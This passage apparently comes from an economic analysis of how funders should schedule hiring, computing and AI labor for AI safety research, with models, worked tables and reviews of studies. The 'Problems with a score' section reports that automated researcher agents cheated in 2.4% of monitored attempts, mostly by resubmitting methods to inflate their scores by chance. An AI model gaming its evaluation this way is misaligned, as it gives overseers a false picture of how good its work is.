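But an experiment that was large in 2016 is tiny now, and researchers may need to test ideas on models close in size to the best ones. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, using the number of experiments a company can run at that scale as the input. The estimate falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value near zero would mean that researchers and large experiments are almost perfect complements.

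The same purchases can support both answers, depending on whether they are measured in computing or in experiments. Suppose the price of computing halves while the newest model needs ten times as much of it. A full-scale experiment then costs five times as much. The companies bought far more computing as it became cheaper, as they would with a substitute. But they also put a growing share of their spending into experiments that had become more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't easily do without them.

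We can't tell from the data which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the headcounts include sales and operations staff. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumption nearly fixes the number of large experiments, so the second estimate could be badly wrong. An earlier model, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), set the elasticity between computing and scientists at 1, which lies between the two estimates.

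Whitfill and Wu's two estimates measure how well thinking can replace experiments, so neither is the σ of the example above. In their theory, an AI researcher replaces a human one perfectly. If the second estimate is right, a shortage of processors would soon limit even flawless AI researchers. This may slow safety research less than capability research, because many safety experiments use small models. But some dangerous behavior may appear only in the largest models, or only after an agent has worked for days, and testing for it will be slow and expensive.

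### Problems with a score

Chen and colleagues studied problems on which AI labor should do well. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to build automated researchers and had them try to correct ten faults in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). Five agents worked on each fault. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, and received a score based on three to five tests. It could keep trying for up to 48 hours. The evaluation rejected any method that noticeably damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen.

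For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours on a method of their own. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

That result makes the agents look better than they are, because they could test about 150 methods and learn from each score, while a human researcher submitted an idea once and never saw its score. The highest of 150 noisy scores is also partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison, and they note that researchers at leading companies might have produced stronger ideas. Even so, five agents running for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960, excluding the cost of processors, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

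Human guidance made no visible difference either. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea scored about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. But people had already done much of the difficult thinking by choosing the faults, checking that the tests measured them, and writing rules against cheating. A monitoring system still caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, and the true rate could be higher. Most of the detected cases were agents resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

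Another trial was closer to real development. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The agent raised the model's score on a simulated safety audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. Because the agent was optimizing for that audit, the score may overstate the model's safety. None of these trials tested whether the improvements survive extensive further training. They also provide little evidence about faults that nobody yet knows how to measure, including some of the most worrying ones.

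### Problems without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research questions that had no score to improve. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and asked an agent built on Opus 4.8 to answer it. The agent had six days, $3,000 for the language model, and separate credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers. They gave one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

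The agents handled all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing setups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers, but their judgment was poor. Each began with reasonable ideas, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same flaws that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

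A larger budget probably wouldn't have fixed either paper. One agent used just over a third of its $3,000 and the other about 40%, although Kirgis and colleagues had encouraged them to spend the rest. When the researchers repeated one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it used the whole budget in just over two days and made many of the same mistakes. AI labor can therefore also have limited absorptive capacity, even without the need to hire.

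Checking the work can also cost more than producing it. Kirgis and colleagues write that a thorough review takes an expert days. Two eight-hour days at $150 an hour cost $2,400, about twice the language model cost of either Opus agent.

Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Some leading members of the team disclose that they were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team also plans to test newer models, which may do better. Perhaps most importantly for a funder, the agents worked almost entirely alone. A researcher who looked at the results every morning might have rescued a promising idea on the second day with an hour or so of attention.

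### Who reads what the agents write?

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen to that attention when AI labor spreads through a whole organization. The study followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a one-year goal of doubling the number of code changes each engineer completed. The average active developer went from 21.2 proposed changes a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

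The doubling took ten months, so even AI labor didn't reach full effect in days. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer began using the tools, then kept growing with experience. After adjusting for company-wide trends, He and colleagues attribute a 46% gain to AI use.

Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on the main coding tool rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while output, measured in code changes per developer, rose by a factor of 1.7. If spending alone had caused that growth, output would scale as spending to the power 0.18, an even flatter curve than Cook and Corlouer's 0.3. This estimate is rough because the models improved and the changes got larger over the same months. Even $856 a month is small compared with an engineer's salary.

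The company ran short of reviewers. A colleague normally reads each change before it goes into a program. The number of changes grew 3.1-fold, partly because the company had more developers, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from 19% to 84%.

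He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, since developers didn't undo a larger share of their changes. But defects can surface later, and the number of changes doesn't measure how useful they are. The company didn't assign the tools at random, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The case was also unusually favorable, with no limits on spending and many new projects. The gain was small and statistically insignificant in code written before 2022.

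Open-source AI research shows a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects from 224 organizations. Humans reviewed about 80% of the changes with no detectable AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the analysis adjusts for who contributed the changes. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI use, and later fell below 30%.

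Unchecked work is probably more dangerous in safety research than in ordinary software. Somebody will notice if a bad change crashes a customer service program, but a mistaken result that a model is safe might go unnoticed until after the company has released it. If a senior researcher can spend ten hours a week checking results and each takes five hours, the team can rely on two new results a week, however many its agents produce.

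### Less work for juniors, more for seniors?

The employers that MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 expected AI to make senior judgment more valuable. They said that experienced engineers get far more out of AI tools because they can tell when the code is badly designed, while juniors often accept it uncritically and someone has to rewrite it later. The employers expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work that others had planned.

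The company data support this only weakly. After adopting AI, ordinary engineers completed about 27% more changes, senior engineers 42% more, and staff engineers, the next level up, 39% more, but the differences between levels weren't statistically significant. Counting changes would also miss the rewriting the employers complained about. The rejected papers fit the employers' view much better, because the agents lacked the judgment that senior researchers are supposed to have. The automated researchers fit it less well, at least once somebody has built a good test. The value of senior judgment may therefore depend on how much of safety research people can turn into problems with a score.

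If employers act on these expectations, they may train fewer future seniors. In the earlier model of juniors and seniors, three juniors per senior produced growth of 27.5% a year. If each senior spends a third of their supervision time on agents and takes on only two juniors, growth falls to 15% and the doubling time rises from 2.5 years to 4.6. An organization that makes this trade may do more research this year, but the field will later have fewer people who can direct and check AI labor. Agents could also help juniors learn faster, because a newcomer who can run ten experiments a week gets more practice in choosing them. If training took three years instead of four, growth would recover to about 23%.

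### Models where research is computing

Gan's model goes furthest in replacing people with computing. It describes an AI company as AI progresses from fully automating software engineering to dominating top human experts at almost everything, which takes 18 months without regulation. The company divides its computing between capability research (50%), safety research (5%) and customers (45%). A regulator wants to lower the risk of catastrophe without hurting customers too much or delaying progress by more than a year.

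The conversion function depends only on *s*, the share of computing that goes to safety research:

y = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 0.05)

Here *y* is the speed of learning relative to its speed at the usual 5% share. Half of the learning continues without any dedicated computing, for example because the company studies AI models already in use. Doubling the safety share to 10% speeds up learning by 21%, and raising it to 14.77% speeds it up by 36%. The model doesn't include researchers, so the company can nearly triple its safety effort immediately. Other uses of computing limit the increase. Taking the extra share from customers gives them less service now, while taking it from capability research delays better AI models.

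Because the formula leaves out people, it may make large speedups look too easy to achieve. If the company put all its computing into safety research, the formula would give 2.74 times the usual speed of learning. In the earlier example with σ = 0.5, a twentyfold increase in AI labor gives a multiple of only 1.90, because the same number of researchers would have to direct and check the work. Both sets of parameters are guesses, but the gap shows how much could depend on staff whom the model doesn't count.

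Gan finds that safety research should get its largest share of computing, relative to customers, early on, because knowledge gained early reduces the danger in every later month, while computing for customers becomes more valuable as models improve. In the main version, the ratio of safety computing to customer computing falls by at least 10% a month. When safety research is front-loaded and customers pay for it, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. The 75% is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In another case Gan gives, the probability falls from 25% to 14%.

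The lesson for philanthropic funders is that lasting knowledge is worth more when it comes before most of the danger. The result doesn't imply that a foundation should spend its money as fast as possible today, because Gan's timeline starts only when AI can automate software engineering. A foundation can also keep its money and perhaps buy better AI labor later, whereas a company can't store an idle hour of computing.

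The result also depends on measuring safety research by its share of total computing. Total computing doubles every six months in the model, so a purchase of fixed size is only half as large a share if made six months later, which favors buying early. If the absolute amount matters instead, this reason to buy early disappears. Gan shows that when the output of safety research grows with the square root of total computing, growth in computing no longer favors acting early, though early knowledge still gives longer protection. Waiting can even be better if the productivity of safety research grows by well over 5.5% a month, perhaps because the most useful experiments need stronger models.

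Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, as Gan points out in the companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). At the productivity Gan assumes, a company that put all its computing into safety research would halve the monthly danger every 2.9 months. Meeting a proposed limit of roughly 1% a month would take at least 17 months, which fits within the 30 months available. If safety research is only half as productive, it would take at least 34 months, and the company could not meet both the limit and the deadline.

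## Why do the best hiring and spending schedules differ?

A funder usually has to do most of its hiring well before its spending peaks, because a researcher who joins today will draw a salary for years. Models that only track money miss this gap. A simple model with one stock of money and one stock of researchers can show it:

M′ = r × M − w × L − c(h)

L′ = h − δ × L

*M* is the funder's capital, which earns a return at rate *r*, and M′ is its change per year. *L* is the number of researchers and *w* is yearly pay per researcher, so w × L is the yearly salary bill. *h* is the number of people hired per year, and c(h) is the adjustment cost of hiring them, converted into money. A fraction δ of researchers leave each year. New donations are left out.

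The funder controls *h* directly but not *L*. Apart from c(h), this year's spending depends on how many people joined in earlier years and stayed. In Cook and Corlouer's main model, by contrast, the funder sets spending directly and can change it immediately.

### The last hire worth making

Suppose one more year of a researcher's work is worth *b* dollars to the funder. After paying the salary, the funder gains b − w. A hire made now brings this gain every year until the person leaves or AGI arrives. If AGI is *T* years away, the hire is worth

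q = (b − w) × (1 − e^(−(r + δ) × T)) / (r + δ)

on top of the salary. The return *r* appears because the funder could have invested the money instead, and δ because the person might quit.

The funder should keep hiring until the cost of adding one more researcher now, c′(h), equals *q*, the value of that person's work over the time left, minus their pay. Stopping sooner would pass up researchers worth more than they cost to add, while hiring beyond that point would use money that would do better elsewhere.

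If a researcher earns $300,000 a year and does work worth $400,000 a year, investments return 7% a year, and 10% of staff leave each year, then a hire made five years before AGI is worth $337,000 beyond salary. This falls to $235,000 with three years left and $92,000 with one year left, because an equally good researcher has less time to work.

Now take an organization with 100 researchers and hiring costs of $3,500 × h², which means that one more hire costs $7,000 × h. Setting that equal to *q* at every date gives the best schedule:

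| Years from now | Hires per year | Researchers | Salaries per year | Salaries and hiring costs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 100 | $30 million | $38 million |
| 1 | 41 | 133 | $40 million | $46 million |
| 2 | 34 | 156 | $47 million | $51 million |
| 3 | 24 | 169 | $51 million | $53 million |
| 4 | 13 | 171 | $51 million | $52 million |
| 5 | 0 | 161 | $48 million | $48 million |

Under the best schedule, hiring is fastest on the first day, falls to half that rate by the third year, and reaches zero at the deadline. Spending rises for about three years and is still above its starting level when hiring stops. The high spending in the third year, shown in the last column, therefore doesn't mean that the organization should do most of its hiring then.

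The inputs are invented, and *b* probably wouldn't stay at $400,000, because extra researchers tend to add less as a team grows. That would make the early burst of hiring smaller. The burst would still come before the peak in spending, because someone hired close to the deadline has little time to do enough work to justify the cost.

### Why researchers can't all arrive at once

A funder could pay grantees a billion dollars in a single day, and *M* would drop by that amount. *L* changes only through hiring and departures, and the quadratic cost makes a sudden jump very expensive. By the formula above, adding 70 researchers over a year costs about $17 million, while adding them all in one day costs about $6 billion.

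A fair objection to the formula is that no organization would really face a bill like that. Hamermesh (1988), in *Labor Demand and the Structure of Adjustment Costs*, used monthly data from individual plants and found that a plant kept the same workforce after a small change in demand but jumped straight to a new level after a large one. Adding together plants that faced different shocks produced the smooth adjustment that many economists had assumed. Economists usually also assume that laying off ten people costs as much as hiring ten. Hamermesh and Pfann (1996), in *Adjustment Costs in Factor Demand*, surveyed newer studies of this kind and judged the standard quadratic, symmetric cost inferior to the alternatives.

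So one safety organization may be right to stay the same size for two years and then double. The field as a whole can't do this as easily, because newcomers need experienced people to train them, wherever they work. Smooth growth across the field also depends on organizations growing at different times. If one foundation gives thirty grantees enough money to double in the same spring, they will all look for the same few research leads.

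Recruitment and training costs also come before the research they make possible. The organization that grew from ten researchers to twenty needed about 16 months to catch up. A budget that only covers research as it happens will therefore start the spending too late.

### Five years and $10 billion

As an illustration, suppose that the field has 1,500 researchers, AGI is exactly five years away, and a single $10 billion fund pays everyone $300,000 a year. The field can grow by at most 27.5% a year, the limit from the illustrative model of juniors and seniors. If it starts growing at once, its total research labor before the deadline is

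1,500 × (e^(0.275 × 5) − 1) / 0.275 ≈ 16,100 researcher-years

If the fund keeps the field at 1,500 people for a while and then lets it grow as fast as it can, the totals are smaller:

| Growth starts | Researchers at the deadline | Researcher-years | Salaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 5,900 | 16,100 | $4.8 billion |
| After one year | 4,500 | 12,400 | $3.7 billion |
| After two years | 3,400 | 10,000 | $3.0 billion |
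| After three years | 2,600 | 8,500 | $2.6 billion |
| Never | 1,500 | 7,500 | $2.3 billion |

The first year of delay reduces total research labor by about 3,700 researcher-years, more than twice what the whole field now produces in a year. This is because the field spends an extra year with 1,500 researchers and loses the last year of its growth, when it would have had over 5,000 on average.

Even at the fastest hiring pace, the fund can't spend more than half of its money on this labor before the deadline. Waiting two years saves another $1.8 billion in salaries, but the fund then has no researchers to spend it on in time. To use up the full $10 billion, the fund would have to spend about $620,000 per researcher-year, over twice the assumed salary. Spending some of that on computing or research managers might be worthwhile, but it wouldn't add researchers. If salaries rise by 15% a year,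 the fastest path costs about $7.5 billion, which reduces the surplus to about $2.5 billion.

The figure of 16,100 researcher-years is an overestimate, because it counts newcomers as fully productive from the first day. In the earlier training example, each newcomer reduced research by a net 0.3 researcher-years during the first year. At that rate, growing at once gives the equivalent of 11,300 experienced researcher-years, and waiting two years gives about 8,050, not much more than the 7,500 from never hiring. Starting at once but stopping hiring about 16 months before the deadline would raise the total to about 11,600 and cut the salary bill by about $330 million, because anyone hired later wouldn't do enough research by the deadline to make up for the research lost to training them.

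Turning the growth formula around gives the lead time, the number of years a field needs to become *m* times as large when it grows at rate *g*:

lead time = ln(m) / g

Quadrupling the number of researchers takes about five years at a growth rate of 27.5% and under three at 50%. It takes more than eight at 16.5%, the rate in the stricter version of the training model. At 27.5%, a funder who wants 6,000 researchers at the end of 2031 would have to start now.

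A late start is much easier to make up for with computing than with training people. In Gan's model of an AI company, the company's computing quadruples in a year. A company that starts development a year late can therefore follow the original research path with an eighth of its computing instead of half, and use the rest for safety research or customers. A field that waits a year before training people doesn't gain a similar surplus of mentors.

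### When money is the limit

With ten years to go instead of five, growth at 27.5% would use up the $10 billion in a little over seven years, ignoring investment returns. The fund would then run out of money while there were still people to hire. If neither pay nor capital grew, the fund could buy about 33,300 researcher-years on any schedule the field could follow. The choice of when to spend would therefore depend on how investment returns compare with pay growth.

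After *t* years, a saved dollar buys this much labor compared with today:

((1 + r) / (1 + g_pay))^t

Here g_pay is the yearly growth rate of pay. Suppose $3 million buys ten researcher-years now. If the money earns 7% a year, it becomes $4.2 million after five years. If pay rises by 15% a year, a researcher-year then costs about $603,000, so the money buys only seven, or 30% less labor than it would now. If pay rises by 3% a year, the money buys 21% more. If the money grew at 20% a year, the rate Cook and Corlouer assumed at the start of their model, it would buy 24% more labor even with pay rising by 15%.

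Holding technology stocks gives a funder some protection against rising pay, since stock prices and pay both tend to rise in an AI boom. The protection may disappear if technology companies keep hiring after their share prices fall.

High returns are a reason to wait only if the funder will be able to hire people with the proceeds. In the five-year example, doubling the fund's returns would only increase the surplus. In Cook and Corlouer's model, the best plan leaves no capital at the end of the planning period, which is possible because spending has no upper limit. With a limit on hiring, even a funder who planned perfectly might reach the deadline with billions of dollars unspent.

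### Saving for AI labor

The best reason to save money may be that AI systems will soon do much more research per dollar. The same $3 million, saved for three years at 7%, becomes almost $3.7 million. If $100,000 of AI labor can then do as much useful research as one researcher does in a year, the savings will buy the equivalent of about 37 researcher-years, instead of the ten available now.

Whether that gamble is worthwhile depends on what happens if it fails. If AI labor disappoints but AGI is still years away, the funder can still hire people at the new, higher salaries and get about eight researcher-years. Saving then pays off on average if the chance of cheap, capable AI labor is above 7%. But if failure means that AGI arrived first and the money is useless, the chance has to be above 27%. A funder who expects good AI researchers to appear only a few months before AGI should be much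 more reluctant to wait, since every other safety funder would be trying to buy computing power in the same months.

Someone also has to direct and check the AI systems' work. If each researcher-year of AI labor takes a tenth of a senior researcher's year, 37 researcher-years need 3.7 years of senior time. That time is hard to buy at short notice, and many of the people who could provide it in 2030 would have to start training now. The rejected papers and overloaded reviewers described earlier suggest that a tenth may be too low for problems without a clear score. So saving money for AI labor makes it more valuable to hire future senior researchers early, at least until AI systems can check each other reliably.

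Delaying spending also carries the risk that a catastrophe happens first. In Gan's comparison of earlier and later pauses in AI development, what researchers learn in a later pause has less time to go out of date, but the pause can't undo a breach of a safety limit that has already happened. Similarly, money that a philanthropist reserves for 2029 can't help prevent a catastrophe in 2028.

The two goals conflict less for a very large funder. The fund in the five-year example has about $5.2 billion left after hiring as fast as it can, and it could set all of that aside for AI labor without hiring fewer people. A donor with $3 million, or a funder who expects AGI in fifteen years, has to choose between the two goals.

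### Waiting to know more

Early research may also go into the wrong problem. The philosopher Toby Ord discussed this in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project on when to work on existential risks. Someone who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may later learn that another risk mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done then had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

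He still saw reasons for people to join early. Work that attracts and trains more people, or helps them choose a better direction, could be worth ten times as much if done early, and skills and influence remain useful when priorities change. He also warned against saving research labor for the last possible year, because some problems have to be solved in sequence, though he wasn't sure how many years of lead time that requires. He therefore advised recruiting and training people first and moving them into specialized research later. But he gave this advice when the expert surveys he cited put human-level AI around 2040 or 2050. If five years remain, a researcher who spends the first three preparing has only two left to use that preparation.

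One reader of the essay replied that people often find out which problems matter by doing concrete research, and that interesting results attract researchers better than talk about future research. This makes it less appealing to train people strictly before they do research. An apprentice who works on a real problem learns while producing some evidence about whether it was the right problem to work on.

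Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that uncertainty about the deadline favors doing some direct research early. If AI comes late, many other people will have had time to work on the problem, so an extra researcher today adds little. If it comes soon, only the people already working can help. He compared the value of extra work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with the value of work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years away:

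value of work on early AI / value of work on late AI = chance ratio × relevance ratio × resource ratio

The first ratio compares how likely the two cases are. The second compares how relevant today's work would be in each, and the third is how many times more resources the late problem will eventually receive. Median estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work aimed at early AI is about three times as valuable as work aimed at late AI, even though early AI is much less likely.

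In a second model, where work done today also draws in more work later, the ratio falls to 0.66, so work aimed at late AI is about 50% more valuable. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models. Each figure comes from only five to eight estimates, and those for the resource ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30, so the figures are too uncertain to determine how to divide a budget. But they make it hard to defend putting all new hires into training or all into urgent research.

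### When fast hiring backfires

Hiring quickly is a mistake if the deadline comes before new staff have added more research time than their training used. With the earlier training figures, a field of 1,500 researchers that grows at full speed for one year produces about 1,430 researcher-years, 70 fewer than if it had hired nobody. Over two years, the total is roughly the same as without hiring, because the time spent training the last recruits cancels the gains from the first. A funder who is confident that AGI will arrive within two years would probably do better to buy computing power, give senior researchers assistants, and pay people enough to stay.

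The opposite danger is that AGI comes later than expected and the money runs out. Suppose the $10 billion fund earns 7% a year and grows the field at full speed for five years at constant pay. It then has about $8.6 billion left and pays 5,900 researchers a total of $1.8 billion a year. If AGI hasn't arrived and nobody else gives money, the fund can keep paying them all for about six more years. Paying them indefinitely out of returns would take about $25 billion. If a stock market crash halved the $8.6 billion, the fund would be empty in under three years.

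Researchers are slow to train but quick to lose, so a cut is much harder to recover from than a missed chance to expand in a good year. A fund that recovers in 2033 after a crash can't rehire a team that broke up in 2031 if its members have settled into other jobs. Young biologists who trained while the NIH budget doubled had a milder version of this problem, since the budget then stopped growing but wasn't slashed.

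This is a reason to stop growing at a size the funder could support for a while, and to recheck that size whenever timelines or asset prices change. It isn't a strong reason to grow slowly if AGI is likely soon, because a collapse in year eight does no harm to research that mattered in year four.

### If nobody knows the deadline

A funder with a known deadline should reduce hiring as it approaches. With an unknown deadline, there may be no such point. Suppose AGI arrives at a constant rate *p* per year, and research has no value afterward. The value of one more hire becomes

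q = (b − w) / (r + δ + p)

With *p* at 20%, the average wait is five years. In the earlier example, a hire is worth $270,000 beyond salary, compared with $337,000 when the funder knows that AGI is exactly five years away. The uncertain funder at first hires 20% fewer people. But for this funder the value of a hire doesn't fall over time, so after about a year and a half they are hiring faster than the funder with a fixed date. If *p* is 5%, a hire is worth $455,000, and if it is 50%, only $149,000.

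Real forecasts don't have a constant rate. In his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord argued that experts disagree too much for anyone to plan around a single year. His median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years away. He gives it about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so a project that takes five years to produce results keeps roughly 80% of its value. He lists training students in AI safety as one such project.

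Shorter timelines reduce that value considerably. According to Ord, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gives a median of 2030 for AI that at least equals top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. On that estimate, someone who begins four years of training at the end of 2026 would have about an even chance of finishing before such AI arrives. Training may still be worthwhile at half its value. Ord notes that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best, and he guesses that an option taking 5 to 10 years to produce benefits would remain the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

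He also thinks that people who work on AI risk may be focusing too much on early arrival, while governments and the rest of society do too little to prepare for it. If he is right, safety funders should be somewhat more willing to pay for long training than the mood in the field suggests. If other funders are all preparing for 2028, a foundation can do more good by preparing for 2035 than its own forecast alone would imply, and vice versa.

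### Keeping the two schedules apart

Funders can commit money early without paying it out early. Suppose the fund in the five-year example promises each new researcher three years of salary. In the first year the field grows by about 475 people, so the fund commits $427 million. Because the researchers join over the course of the year, it pays them only about $68 million that year. The rest stays invested, though most of it must be in safe assets. The promise also lets an organization hire for work that lasts longer than its current grant.

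As with any three-year grant, money may keep going to a project that has failed. The fund could reduce this risk by promising support to researchers instead of projects, so that they can take their funding to a better project. It could also agree in advance on what would end the support, such as an organization failing to fill its senior posts.

A separate reserve protects people who have already joined. At the end of the five-year example, one year of salaries for the whole field costs $1.8 billion, so the $5.2 billion that the fund couldn't spend on hiring would cover almost three years. The same reserve can also pay for AI labor if AI becomes good enough, but the fund shouldn't count the money twice, because whatever it spends on computing just before a crash is no longer available for salaries.

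Early money is probably most useful for raising the growth limit. In the model of juniors and seniors, the field's maximum growth rises from 27.5% to 40% a year if research managers and better programs let each senior supervise four juniors instead of three without making the training worse. If this takes a year to arrange, the field grows at 27.5% in the first year and 40% in the other four, and produces about 21,200 researcher-years by the deadline instead of 16,100. The additional salaries come to about $1.5 billion, which the fund has but couldn't otherwise have spent on researchers in time. If the fund waits until the fourth year, when the rising salary bill makes the shortage of mentors more obvious, the field has only a year or so left to benefit.
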